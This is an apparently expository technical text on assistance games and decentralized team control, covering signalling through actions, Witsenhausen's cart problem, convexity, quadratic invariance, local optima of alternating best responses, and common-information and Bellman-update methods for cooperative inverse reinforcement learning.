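Suppose the human always makes two of the preferred kind. The assistant never expects to see one of each. If it sees this anyway, it assumes that a human who wanted staples made a mistake, and it makes 90 staples. One of each would then bring the human 1 + 90(1 − θ) = 91 − 90θ. Two staples bring 92 − 92θ, which is more when θ is below 1/2, and two paperclips bring 92θ, which is more when θ is above 1/2. At θ = 1/2 all three bring 46, so the human never gains by making one of each.

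The assistant cannot raise the score by changing its reply either, because it would be replying to something that never happens. The pair is therefore person-by-person optimal, with a score of 69.

So far this puts no condition on what the assistant believes. For its reply also to be sensible in the rare case where the person slips and makes one of each, the assistant's average for θ after the slip must be at most 4/9. Suppose slips are equally common at every θ below 1/2, and also equally common at every θ above 1/2, though the two rates may differ. If the assistant thinks the slip came from a person who wanted staples with probability p, its average is p/4 + 3(1 − p)/4 = 3/4 − p/2, which is at most 4/9 when p is at least 11/18, or about 61 percent. A belief equally lopsided towards paperclips supports the mirror image, in which the assistant answers the slip with 90 paperclips.

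An assistant that expects both sorts of people to make mistakes equally often estimates an average of 1/2 and makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples. The human can then benefit from signalling, and the trap disappears. The same happens under any model of human error that treats paperclips and staples alike. This trap is therefore rather fragile, although the human has to know or guess how the assistant would respond before trying the signal.

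### Demonstrations that teach

Inverse reinforcement learning traditionally assumes that the observed person is an expert who does what is best in the situation, regardless of the observer. In the office-supplies game, an expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2. An assistant that assumes expertise therefore infers θ = 1/2 when the human makes one of each, and makes 50 of each itself. But the human's best response to that assistant is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, which is not expert behaviour.

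Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a theorem that in some games, if the assistant responds optimally to an expert, the human's best response is to stop acting like an expert. In this game, the assistant is wrong about how the human chooses, but the average over the true range also happens to be 1/2, so its reply is correct and the pair reach 69.272. In general, an assistant with the wrong model of the human could draw the wrong conclusion from the human's teaching.

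Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested how much teaching could matter in a larger task. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for half the available time, starting from the middle. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The reward of a square depended on its distance from several known centres, and θ set the weight of each centre. The robot inferred θ with a standard method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats paths with higher reward as more likely.

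The experiment compared an expert that steered toward reward with an instructive demonstrator that also tried to visit features similar to those the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true θ. In one example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where the maximum was. The instructive demonstrator visited both good areas.

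The comparison covered 500 randomly drawn rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, and both demonstrators faced the same rewards. After instructive demonstrations, the robot lost less reward from errors in its estimate of θ, and its estimates were more accurate on two other measures. All three differences were highly significant. The advantage on both accuracy measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take as a sign that a reward with fewer parameters is easier to teach.

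A follow-up varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be. The robot did best with an intermediate setting. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the path. When it expected perfect behaviour instead, many different rewards would have led to the same path, so the human could not show it which reward was correct.

This is early evidence that instructive behaviour is useful beyond a three-action example. However, the experiment involved no people, only a simulated human that knew how the robot learned and computed its demonstration accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that experienced users will also come to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, but the experiment did not test this.

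### Could the human just say it?

One could object that the human doesn't need to signal through actions because they could tell the assistant what they want. John Doyle made the engineering version of this objection to Witsenhausen's problem. He argued that designers can usually install a communication link between two controllers, so a problem that forces them to communicate through the cart may be artificially hard.

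The assistance game already includes speech as an action with little or no direct effect on the reward. In Wolitzky's terms, speech is cheap talk, a message that does not itself affect payoffs. The strength of the objection depends on how good the channel is and how much effort it takes to use.

The objection is correct if using the channel carries no penalty and the channel is noiseless, fast enough and able to carry everything the sender knows. In the office-supplies game, the human could announce θ and then make two of the preferred kind, and the pair would score 69.278, the same as the planner. For cart-like problems, Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, draw the same conclusion from earlier work by Ho and Chang, provided the message arrives before the effect of the action.

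Once the pair have the best signalling plan, an announcement that takes no time or attention adds only 0.006 on average. Suppose instead that telling the assistant "make some of each" takes time or attention worth c. Before subtracting c, the human gains most from speaking at θ = 41/92, where it saves them from making a paperclip they do not really want, but the gain is only 10/92 ≈ 0.109. If c is larger than that, the human should never speak and should make one of each instead. Speech would add much more for a pair stuck at 69, 0.278 on average if it were complete and took no time or attention.

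A free channel can also be too narrow, like the two buttons for four documents.

Grover and Sahai (2010) reply to Doyle in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* that no real link has unlimited capacity or perfect reliability, and that a very good one costs money to install and run. In a companion paper on implicit and explicit communication, they work out how to use an imperfect link. Suppose the person in the corridor can send the assistant R bits without error. Using them for the obvious message, a rough description of where the cart is, would waste most of them because the camera image already gives the rough position.

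Grover and Sahai use the bits for what the image cannot show. With R = 1, for example,

1. the marks along the corridor alternate between red and blue;
2. the person pushes the cart to the nearest mark and sends its colour;
3. the assistant reaches for the mark of that colour nearest to the position in the image.

The assistant now confuses two marks only if they have the same colour, and marks of the same colour are twice as far apart as neighbouring marks. In the standard case, marks 6.6 metres apart carry a pushing penalty of about 0.145. With two colours, the marks can be 3.3 metres apart without causing more mistakes, and the penalty falls to about 0.036. With R bits there are 2^R colours, and the penalty falls by a factor of 4^R, as long as the marks are still far enough apart that the assistant needs to distinguish them.

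The colour and the image together identify the mark, although the colour alone gives almost no information about where the cart is and the image alone cannot distinguish neighbouring marks. Martins had earlier proposed sending the cart's position over a noisy link while also using marks, which partly sends the same information twice. Grover and Sahai show that their scheme can outperform his by an arbitrarily large factor when the quality of the link increases in step with the uncertainty about the cart's starting position.

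For very long rows of carts handled together, Grover and Sahai prove that colours, with simpler schemes where marks are no use, come within a factor of 64 of the optimum for every k, σ and R. Their numerical bound is below 8. For a single cart, their bound is a constant factor for each fixed R, but that factor grows without limit as R increases.

This reply is a stronger defence of signalling in cart problems than in assistance games. Grover and Sahai distinguish an implicit channel, where the system carries the message, from an implicit message, which the sender's actions can alter. The cart problem has both, and they attribute the largest advantages of acting over speaking to the implicit message. In an assistance game the message is θ, which is fixed whatever the human does, so only the channel is implicit.

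Speech also has the advantage of relying on a language people already share. An assistant can interpret "staples, please" from a human it has never met, while the meaning of one paperclip and one staple depends on a convention the two may not have. The remaining reasons to signal through actions are that people often cannot state their preferences precisely and may prefer to spend their effort on the task instead of on explaining.

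### The controlled system as a channel

Sometimes the agents cannot communicate directly, for instance because an adversary jams the link. Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, study a case that is close to an assistance game. A leader and a follower steer a linear system towards a target that only the leader knows. Random noise disturbs the system, but both see its state exactly at every step. The target corresponds to θ because it is fixed and the follower needs to know it.

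In one dimension, let the state follow x_{t+1} = Ax_t + v_t + q_t + w_t, where v_t is the leader's input, q_t the follower's and w_t the noise. The follower knows the old state, the new state and its own input. It can subtract what it knows and is left with v_t + w_t, the leader's input plus noise. The system has become a noisy communication channel, and the leader can use it at every step:

1. Both agents compute the follower's current estimate of the target, which the leader can do because it sees the same states.
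2. Both steer towards that estimate, even though the leader knows it is wrong.
3. The leader adds a signal proportional to the follower's remaining error.
4. The follower subtracts the part of the leader's input it could predict, reads the signal through the noise and corrects its estimate.

If the signal has variance S and the noise has variance W, each step divides the variance of the follower's error by 1 + S/W. When S equals W, the error variance halves at each step, so after ten steps less than a thousandth of it is left. Chen and Gündüz prove that the error also goes to zero in higher dimensions if the signal in every direction stays above some minimum strength. If the leader can influence only part of the system, it transmits the components of the target in turn.

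To keep the mathematics manageable, Chen and Gündüz have the leader steer towards a target it knows to be wrong. They note that it is unclear whether steering towards the true target would do better.

Chen and Gündüz simulated a system with a four-dimensional state and compared the cost with a lower bound, which is the cost when the follower knows the target from the start. A leader who worked alone typically had more than twice that cost. With signalling, the cost came close to the bound when they optimized the strength of the signal, and a simple rule that reduced the strength by 12 percent per step also did well. The optimized signal informed the follower more slowly than the simple rule did, because a strong early signal disturbs the system that the leader and follower are trying to stabilize.

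The lower bound is the cost of a planner who knows everything, so the information loss is at most the gap between the signalling scheme and the bound, which is small for the systems tested. However, these simulations cover only a few randomly chosen targets, and both agents see the state without error. If each agent had a separate, noisy view of the state, the leader would no longer know what the follower believes.

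How well linear signals work also depends on the follower's memory. In the chain of controllers that Zhu and Başar analyse, the first sees the starting state exactly, but each later one has only a noisy view of the current state and none of its predecessors' observations. All but the last controller must use linear rules. Zhu and Başar prove that, for any fixed length of chain, the best linear signalling becomes no better than not signalling as uncertainty about the starting state grows. By contrast, Chen and Gündüz's follower adds each correction to everything it has already learned, and linear signals work well in that setting.

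Park and Sahai consider two controllers that both act forever on one number, x, which the system multiplies by a at every step. Each has its own noisy view of x, one clearer than the other. The controller with the clearer view can push x to the nearest point of a fine grid with little effort. After s steps, the system has multiplied the gaps between grid points by aˢ, so if a is large, the other controller can tell the points apart despite its poorer view.

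Rules of this kind can beat the best linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. Park and Sahai prove that when the absolute value of a is at least 2.5, the best choice among these rules and two very simple linear ones is within a factor of 150,000 of the optimum, and they believe the true gap is far smaller. When it is below 2.5, one controller acting alone with a linear rule can get within a factor of six million. Factors this large give little information about actual performance, but they show that the large gains from signalling occur in systems that magnify small differences quickly.

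## Nonconvexity and pairs that neither side can improve alone

When the human and assistant stayed at 69 in the office-supplies game, neither could raise the score by changing only their own rule, although a better pair of rules existed. Under mild conditions, this cannot happen in a convex team problem.

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A cost is convex if its value at any point on such a line is no more than the weighted average of its values at the two ends. For a reward, the inequality is reversed. Suppose the cost is convex, one pair of rules has a cost of 4, and a distant pair has a cost of 2. One percent of the way from the first pair to the second, the cost is at most 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 2 = 3.98. Any step towards the better pair, however small, lowers the cost, so a pair that no small step can improve must have the lowest possible cost.

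### Two codes and a saddle

Suppose a person has one of two equally likely needs and presses one of two buttons. Under code A, left means the first need and right means the second. Code B is the reverse. The person follows code A with probability p and otherwise code B, and the assistant independently reads by code A with probability q. They score 1 if they use the same code and 0 if they don't, so the value is

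V(p, q) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Both pure codes, p = q = 1 and p = q = 0, give a value of 1. Their midpoint, p = q = 1/2, gives only 1/2. The formula can also be written as

V(p, q) = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

If q is 1/2, the last term is zero whatever p is, so the person gains nothing by changing p. Likewise, the assistant gains nothing by changing q if p is 1/2. The pair p = q = 1/2 is therefore person-by-person optimal, but its value is half that of the best pair.

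The midpoint is a saddle point of V. The second derivatives there with respect to p alone and q alone are both 0, and the mixed derivative is 2. V stays the same if only one agent moves. If both move a distance t towards code A, V rises to 1/2 + 2t². If one moves t towards A and the other moves t towards B, V falls to 1/2 − 2t².

A saddle is easy to leave, because once both agents lean slightly towards the same code, each gains by leaning further. In the file-format example, the pair of policies that never uses the new format is harder to leave. If the person uses the new format with probability x and the assistant with probability y, their expected score is 20xy − 5x − 5y. Near x = y = 0 the product xy is negligible, so every small change lowers the score, even one they make together. If they raise x and y equally, the score stays below zero until both probabilities pass 1/2.

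### Randomizing separately and together

The same product appears whenever a person signals to an assistant. If the person takes action a with probability π_H(a | θ) and the assistant responds with u with probability π_A(u | a), the value is

V = Σ P(θ) · π_H(a | θ) · π_A(u | a) · r(a, u; θ)

where the sum runs over all θ, a and u. It is linear in the person's probabilities and linear in the assistant's, but every term multiplies the two. Kulkarni and Coleman (2013), in *An Optimizer's Approach to Stochastic Control Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, use this to prove that some best pair is deterministic. A linear function on a set of probabilities reaches its best value at a corner, where every probability is 0 or 1. One can therefore replace the person's randomized rule with a deterministic one that does at least as well, and then do the same for the assistant.

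The joint behaviours that two agents can produce by randomizing separately do not form a convex set. The midpoint between "both always use code A" and "both always use code B" is a behaviour in which the codes always match and each is used half the time. Two private coin tosses cannot produce it, because they disagree half the time. Kulkarni and Coleman prove that convexity fails in this way whenever both agents have more than one action, and Yüksel and Saldi show the same for static teams. With classical information the set is convex. In that case, the assistant would see both the need and the button, so it could tell which code the person was using.

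The agents can also solve the problem by both seeing a coin flip before they start, then using A on heads and B on tails. Yüksel and Saldi prove that, for static teams, the set of behaviours is convex if the designer can choose the shared randomness freely. A fixed shared source does not guarantee convexity. For example, two agents who share one fair coin cannot always match while using code A a third of the time. Matching every time requires them to fix one code for heads and one for tails, so the probability of A can only be 0, 1/2 or 1.

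Shared randomness does not raise the best achievable value, because the value of a mixture of joint policies is the weighted average of their separate values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Shared randomness also does not make the search easier, because the corners of the new convex set are the same deterministic pairs as before.

### Static and partially nested teams

When actions are numbers, one can also mix two rules by averaging the actions they prescribe. In a static team, no action affects what anyone observes, so averaging two joint policies averages every action and leaves every observation unchanged. So if the cost is convex in the actions, the expected cost is convex in the rules. This convexity is the basis of a theorem that Radner proved in 1962 and Krainak and colleagues later extended. As Yüksel and Saldi restate it, if the cost is also differentiable and certain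 averages are finite, any joint policy that satisfies each agent's own first-order condition is team-optimal.

The theorem needs a smooth cost. Suppose two people lift the ends of a shelf to heights u₁ and u₂, and want it level and one metre up, with the cost

2|u₁ − u₂| + |u₁ + u₂ − 2|

This cost is convex, and it equals 2 when both ends are on the floor. If one person lifts an end by a small distance d, the tilt adds 2d and the extra height saves only d, so neither person gains by lifting alone. Together they could bring the cost to 0. With squares in place of absolute values, the cost on the floor is 4, and lifting one end changes it to 4 − 4d + 3d². This is lower for small d, so either person can now reduce the cost alone. Malikopoulos (2021), in *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, likewise warns that person-by-person improvement may not find the optimum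 when the payoff is concave but made of flat pieces.

The theorem also applies only when actions can be averaged. The file-format example is a static team, since neither agent sees the other's choice, but the theorem doesn't cover it because two file formats can't be averaged.

Once one agent can observe the effect of another's action, the average of two optimal pairs of rules can be worse than either pair, even when the cost is smooth. Suppose the person sees θ, which is 1 or −1, and sends a number x. The assistant sees x and answers with u, at a cost of (u − θ)². The rules x = θ and u = x have zero cost, and so do the reversed rules x = −θ and u = −x. Their average is x = 0 and u = 0, which has a cost of 1. The cost is convex in u but not in the pair of rules, because u depends on both rules.

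In a partially nested team, the later agent already knows anything the earlier one could signal. Ho and Chu rewrite such a team as a static one without changing the cost, and Yüksel and Saldi conclude that a convex cost still gives a convex problem.

Witsenhausen found that many nonclassical problems also have a static version, but with a different cost. For the cart in the corridor, one treats the camera image Y as pure noise that the person cannot affect. To make up for this, one multiplies the cost by the factor by which a cart at X₁ changes the likelihood of that image:

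[ k²(X₁ − X₀)² + (X₁ − u₂)² ] · exp(X₁Y − X₁²/2)

The information is now static, but Yüksel and Saldi show that the problem is not convex. They also show that a problem's static versions are either all convex or all nonconvex, so rewriting this one in a different static form would not make it convex.

Some nonclassical problems are still convex. In one of Yüksel and Saldi's examples, two agents each steer their own system, and their actions also affect a third variable that both can observe. The agents could signal through this variable, but each already sees its own system more clearly than the other agent does, and the cost has no term that links the two systems. The signals would not change what either agent does, and the best rules are linear.

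### Quadratic invariance

Rotkowitz and Lall found an algebraic test for linear systems. Let the matrix G describe how actions change observations, let K describe how the agents turn observations into actions, and let S be the set of all K that the information structure allows. S is quadratically invariant under G if KGK is in S for every K in S.

The product KGK describes a path from one agent's observation to its action, through the system to another agent's observation, and then to that agent's action. The test requires that if an observation can influence an action by this route, the second agent must also be allowed to use the observation directly, so there is no reason to send it through the system.

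The cart problem fails the test. With linear rules, the person multiplies X₀ by k₁, the assistant multiplies Y by k₂, and a push changes Y one for one. With semicolons between rows,

K = [k₁, 0; 0, k₂], G = [0, 0; 1, 0], KGK = [0, 0; k₂k₁, 0]

The entry k₂k₁ would have the assistant respond to X₀, which it cannot see. If it could see X₀, S would allow any number in that position and the test would succeed.

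To see why the test leads to convexity, follow an observation around the loop any number of times. Its total effect on the actions is

Q = K + KGK + KGKGK + … = K(I − GK)⁻¹

The whole system's behaviour is linear in Q, apart from a constant. If S passes the test, every term of the sum is in S, so a designer can choose Q from S directly and recover K afterwards. Finding the best linear rules then becomes a convex problem. According to *On the Nearest Quadratically Invariant Information Constraint* (2011), standard software can solve this problem after a further reduction.

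Lessard and Lall (2013), in *Convexity of Decentralized Controller Synthesis*, proved the converse, that under some technical conditions the set of possible Q's is convex only if S is quadratically invariant. In the cart problem, Q is [k₁, 0; k₂k₁, k₂]. Its lower-left entry must equal the product of its diagonal entries, so the possible Q's form a curved surface. This is consistent with the cart problem having two separate minima among linear rules, at a ≈ 0.958 and a ≈ 0.042. The theorem covers only linear rules and doesn't establish whether nonlinear ones would do better.

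### When the target stays put

Bansal and Başar found in 1987 that a small change to Witsenhausen's cost makes linear rules optimal again. In the corridor, their result covers the case where the assistant has to reach for the place where the cart started instead of the place where it now stands:

J = E[ k²(X₁ − X₀)² + (X₀ − u₂)² ]

The second term in Witsenhausen's version is (X₁ − u₂)², which expands to include the product −2X₁u₂. The new cost has no product of the two agents' decisions.

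Unlike the earlier conditions, this one does not remove signalling. The structure is still nonclassical, and the person's only reason to push is now to tell the assistant about X₀. But pushing no longer moves the target, so the person gains nothing by gathering the carts at a few marks where the assistant can easily hit them.

Kulkarni and Coleman set out the original proof, which for the corridor goes as follows:

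1. The assistant's guess cannot contain more information about X₀ than passes through the camera. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.
2. If the average of X₁² is P², at most ½ log(1 + P²) passes through the camera, and the guess therefore has an expected squared error of at least σ²/(1 + P²).
3. The average squared push is at least (P − σ)².
4. The cost is therefore at least k²(P − σ)² + σ²/(1 + P²), and the linear rule X₁ = (P/σ)X₀ reaches this bound exactly.

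For k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the best P is about 6.86 and the cost is about 0.66, compared with 0.96 if the person never pushes. At that P, the person moves every cart about 37 percent further from the midpoint, and no nonlinear rule does better.

As in this version, the human in an assistance game cannot change θ. But the proof also depends on the combination of normal distributions and squared errors. In the office-supplies game, where the human has three actions and θ is uniform, the best rule is a set of thresholds.

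### A relaxation that is sometimes exact

Bansal and Başar's problem is itself nonconvex. Kulkarni and Coleman wanted to know why it could be solved when Witsenhausen's, which looks almost the same, had gone unsolved for decades. They treat both as the minimization of a linear function over the set of joint behaviours, a shape with dents. A convex relaxation replaces this shape with a larger one without dents. The minimum over the larger shape is never above the true minimum. If a point in the original shape attains this minimum, that point solves the original problem.

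In the original shape, the assistant's action may depend only on the image. Kulkarni and Coleman replace this requirement with a weaker one, the data processing inequality from step 1. The resulting shape is larger and includes behaviours that no real pair could carry out, but it is convex. In Bansal and Başar's problem, its best point is a set of linear rules that a real pair can follow. On this view, the inequality matters because it makes the shape convex, and other ways of doing so might solve other problems.

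Kulkarni and Coleman could not solve the relaxed version of Witsenhausen's problem, and they proved that the simplest approach, which uses linear rules, fails. The inequality compares the information the guess has about X₀ with the information the image has about X₁, so it suits costs that split into one part that depends on the guess and X₀ and another that depends on X₁. Witsenhausen's cost does not split this way because it links the guess to X₁.

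Optimizing over the smallest convex set containing the original set would always give the right answer, because all its corners are deterministic pairs of policies. Freely chosen shared randomness produces this same convex set. Kulkarni and Coleman regard describing it in a usable form as an open challenge.

### Where alternating best responses end

Without convexity, designers often search by alternating best responses. They fix the assistant's rule and find the best rule for the person, then fix that rule and find the best one for the assistant, and so on. Malikopoulos lists this "person-by-person approach" among the three general methods for nonclassical teams. Each step is a single-agent problem and never makes the team do worse. But the search stops at any pair that neither agent can improve alone, so the result depends on where it starts.

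Sometimes the search succeeds from almost every starting rule. With four documents and two buttons, 14 of the person's 16 rules use both buttons, and the assistant's best reply to any of them gives the maximum of 1/2. Each of the other two rules uses only one button. If the assistant then picks a document at random for the unused button, there is a 1/4 chance that it picks the same document for both buttons and the search stops at 1/4. Starting from a random rule, the search therefore fails with probability 1/32.

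In the cart problem, the best reply to a linear rule is linear, so a search that starts with linear rules never finds the marks. In the standard case, if the person's first rule leaves the cart at more than about 0.303 of its starting position, the search moves this fraction, a, towards about 0.958. If a starts smaller, it moves towards about 0.042. Either way, the final cost is nearly six times the best known.

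Directly solving the conditions for a person-by-person optimal pair can give equally poor results. In 2020, Telsang and colleagues solved them numerically for k = 0.001 and σ = 1,000 and reached a cost of 0.1137. Evenly spaced marks 12 metres apart would give a cost of about 0.000012, over nine thousand times lower. The numerical method built the person's rule from its values at only seven points, far too few for a corridor this wide.

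Starting the search with many marks is better, but the number of marks then tends to stay the same. That tendency follows from a proof by Ajorlou and Jadbabaie in *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem*. The proof covers rules with an odd number of sloped steps, at least 51. Each step has a slope close to k²/(1 + k²) and one mark where the person leaves the cart alone. The proof also assumes that σ is at least 300, k is close to 1/σ and the marks are far enough apart. If the assistant replies optimally to such a rule and the person then replies optimally to the assistant, the person's new rule has the same number of steps, in nearly the same places.

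Alternating best responses can therefore adjust the marks but never add or remove one. At σ = 1,000, about sixty different numbers of steps meet the conditions, and each has its own person-by-person optimal pair. The adjustment is also extremely slow, because the assistant reaches for the old mark, so the person hardly departs from it, and the assistant then has little reason to reach anywhere else. In each round, a mark moves only about k² of the way towards the average starting position of the carts the person sends to it. At σ = 300 and k = 1/300, it would take tens of thousands of rounds to cover half the distance.

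These pairs are also harder to leave than the saddle in the two-code game. Ajorlou and Jadbabaie prove that they are local minima, so no small enough change lowers the cost, even if both agents change their rules together. To find a better number of marks, a search has to make a large joint change or work through an easier problem first, as Kron and colleagues and Mehmetoglu and colleagues did.

A local minimum need not be a bad solution. As σ grows, with k close to 1/σ, at least one of these pairs has a cost less than 27.8 times the optimum. The true ratio is probably much smaller, because the proof replaces the optimal cost with a lower bound that Ajorlou and Jadbabaie call quite loose. In the standard case, which their theorem does not cover, even the best known cost is 12.5 times that bound.

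## The common-information method and what it assumes

Alternating best responses get stuck because the search changes one rule while the other stays fixed. Choosing both rules together avoids this but requires comparing far more combinations. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) organizes the joint choice so that single-agent methods apply to it.

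### Why one agent's belief is not enough

A single agent can plan over many steps by working backwards, a procedure called dynamic programming. It finds the best last action for every situation it might be in, then the best second-to-last action given what will follow, and so on. If the agent does not see the full state, it uses its belief about the state instead. Mahajan and Mannan explain that this works because, given the agent's belief, the expected future reward of an action does not depend on the rules the agent followed earlier. The agent can therefore choose the best action for each belief separately and never has to compare whole rules.

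In a team, neither agent can do this alone. When the person presses the left button, what the assistant should expect next depends on the rule the person used to choose it. The two agents also know different things, so they hold different beliefs and make different predictions.

Nayyar and colleagues avoid both problems by starting from the common information, which is what both agents know and know that they both know. The agents form the same beliefs from it. Neither agent can predict the other's exact action, but each can know the rule that turns the other's private information into an action.

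### A coordinator who sees only what both agents see

Suppose two agents see the same shared bit, each also sees a private bit, and each then chooses between two actions. A rule assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits an agent might see, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules and there are 16² = 256 pairs of rules.

The method introduces an imaginary coordinator that sees only the shared bit. For each value of that bit, the coordinator gives each agent a rule for choosing an action based on the agent's private bit. Nayyar and colleagues call such a rule a prescription. Each agent has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs for each value of the shared bit. The coordinator can treat the two values separately, so it compares 32 pairs instead of 256 joint policies.

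When the agents act repeatedly, the method works as follows:

1. Split what each agent knows into a common part and a private part.
2. Let the coordinator see the common part and choose a pair of prescriptions, d = (d_H, d_A).
3. Let each agent apply its prescription to its private information and act. Some of what happens, such as the actions themselves, then becomes common. Call this new common information z.
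4. Update the coordinator's belief π about everything it cannot see, which is the state of the world and both agents' private information. Call all of this h.
5. Work backwards from the last step to find the best prescriptions for each belief.

The update in step 4 is Bayes' rule:

π′(h′) = Σ_h π(h) · P(h′, z | h, d) / Σ_h π(h) · P(z | h, d)

The prescriptions d appear on the right-hand side because the coordinator needs to know which rule produced an action in order to interpret it. For a reward r, step 5 uses the Bellman equation

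V_t(π) = max over d of E[ r(h, d) + V_{t+1}(π′) | π, d ]

with V equal to 0 after the last step. (Nayyar and colleagues minimize a cost, so their equation has a minimum.) The coordinator is now a single agent facing a POMDP. Its hidden state is h, its actions are pairs of prescriptions and its observations are the z's.

The coordinator can achieve exactly what the two agents can. Any pair of ordinary rules can be split into pairs of prescriptions, one for each possible value of the common information, and any coordinator plan can be turned back into a pair of rules. If the same chance events occur, both versions lead to the same actions. Each agent can work out the prescriptions from the common information, so nobody needs to send them.

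In the button example, the coordinator pairs each of the person's 16 rules with the assistant's best reply and compares the scores. Alternating best responses can stop at a rule that uses only one button, but the coordinator rejects such a rule because the others score twice as much.

How much the method helps depends on how much the agents share. If they share everything, a prescription is just an action and the method reduces to ordinary planning. If they share nothing, the coordinator never observes anything and has to plan the whole sequence of rules in advance. Planners for such problems often track an occupancy state, the probability distribution over states and private histories that the rules chosen so far produce. Garrido-Merchán classes both approaches as exact reductions, meaning they preserve the value of every joint policy. But computing an occupancy state requires knowing the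 probabilities that govern the system, so it can be used for planning but not, without further assumptions, for learning.

### When θ is the only secret

In an assistance game, only θ is private, so the coordinator's hidden state is a pair (s, θ), with |S|·|Θ| possible values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every assistance game reduces to a POMDP with this many states without loss of value. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state also includes each agent's history of observations. An agent that privately receives one of two signals at each step has over a million possible histories after twenty steps.

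The assistant has no private information, so its belief about θ is the same as the coordinator's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an optimal pair of policies exists in which the assistant's actions depend only on the current state and its belief, and the human's depend on those and θ. Neither agent needs to remember how the belief was formed.

However, this result is about the two agents' rules taken together. Nayyar and colleagues point out that if one agent's rule uses the whole common history, the other's best reply may have to use it too. An assistant that keeps only its belief could therefore do worse with a person who reacts to something that happened ten steps earlier.

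When the human follows a deterministic prescription, the assistant updates its belief by elimination. It sees the action a, rules out every θ for which the prescription gives a different action, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The space of beliefs is still continuous, so a solver that covers every belief has to handle infinitely many. From one known prior, however, elimination can reach only a finite number of beliefs, at most one for each nonempty set of remaining goals. With 10 possible goals, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 such sets, and each further goal roughly doubles this number. The finite limit no longer applies if the human sometimes acts at random.

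The larger difficulty is the number of prescriptions. The assistant's prescription is just an action, but the human's is a table with an action for every θ. The coordinator therefore has

|A_H|^|Θ| · |A_A|

options at each step. With 5 actions each and 10 goals, this is 5¹⁰ × 5 = 48,828,125, and an eleventh goal would multiply it by five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that the reduced problem could remain very hard for this reason.

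### Taking the human's rules out of the search

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the exponential factor by considering the assistant's plan first. A plan σ consists of an action a_A for now and a follow-up plan σ(a_H) for each action the human might take. Once the plan is fixed, a human who knows θ can work out the best action for that θ. The choice for one θ doesn't restrict the choice for another, so the method doesn't have to list whole tables.

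Malik and colleagues build this choice into the Bellman update. For a reward that depends on the state and θ, the value of a plan is

V_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max over a_H of Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A) · V_{σ(a_H)}(s′, θ)

An assistant with belief b then chooses the plan with the highest average value, Σ_θ b(θ)·V_σ(s, θ). With 5 actions and 10 goals, finding the human's best reply in a given state takes 50 evaluations instead of a search through 9,765,625 tables. The number of options at each step falls from 48,828,125 to 5, one for each of the assistant's actions.

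The human's part of this calculation is a best response, like those in the alternating search, but the algorithm computes it for every assistant plan that could still be optimal, not just the current one. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is optimal and that the method reduces the computation in each step by a factor on the order of |A_H|^|Θ|.

The assistant can still have very many plans. With twenty documents and ten buttons, the search no longer includes the person's 10²⁰ rules, but it still includes the assistant's 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, ways to respond to the buttons.

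The update also needs a human who knows everything relevant. It takes a separate maximum for each combination of s and θ, which makes sense only if the human can tell the combinations apart. Suppose the assistant had a private sensor. The human would have to choose one action for all possible readings, and the best choice would depend on how likely each reading was. The maxima would no longer be separate. (Games in which the assistant has private observations come up later.)

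Malik and colleagues tested the update on a cooking task. At each step, a human and a robot each add one ingredient or do nothing, so with two ingredients each agent has three actions. They score 1 if they complete the recipe the human wants. The times below are for exact value iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming, on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Recipes | Coordinator's options per step | Standard update | Modified update |
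|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster. When Malik and colleagues used three ingredients, the standard version had not finished after two hours, while theirs took five seconds. These timings are from 2018. A current computer would run both versions faster, but the number of options would still grow at the same rate.

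The modified update also improved approximate solvers. With four recipes and four ingredients, a method that samples possible futures reached an average score of 0.63 with the update and 0.43 without it, using 30,000 samples in each case. The largest task they solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

The optimal pairs they found include signals that nobody designed. In one task, the human wants either a sandwich or a tomato soup, both of which contain meat and bread. A human who wants soup adds tomatoes first, while one who wants a sandwich waits a turn. Waiting wastes time but lets the robot infer that the recipe is not soup.

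Malik and colleagues also extended the update to humans who make mistakes. They replace the maximum with the probability that the human takes each action, which may be any function of the actions' values. In a common model, the probability is proportional to exp(β·value), so better actions are more likely and a larger β means fewer mistakes. The extended update gives the assistant's best policy for such a human, but that policy need not belong to a team-optimal pair.

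### Memory that shrinks and memory that grows

The common-information method assumes that common information is never lost. The coordinator updates its latest belief, and the agents use the common history to work out which prescriptions applied earlier. Nayyar and colleagues note that the update fails if part of this history disappears. An assistant that begins each session with no record of the last one breaks the assumption, because the person still remembers that session and the information they once shared is now private to the person.

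The coordinator's hidden state includes everything the agents privately remember, so it can grow over time. A fixed θ does not cause this growth, but the state grows at every step if the agents share only their actions and each keeps all its own observations. Nayyar and colleagues have to exclude this case from their infinite-horizon result.

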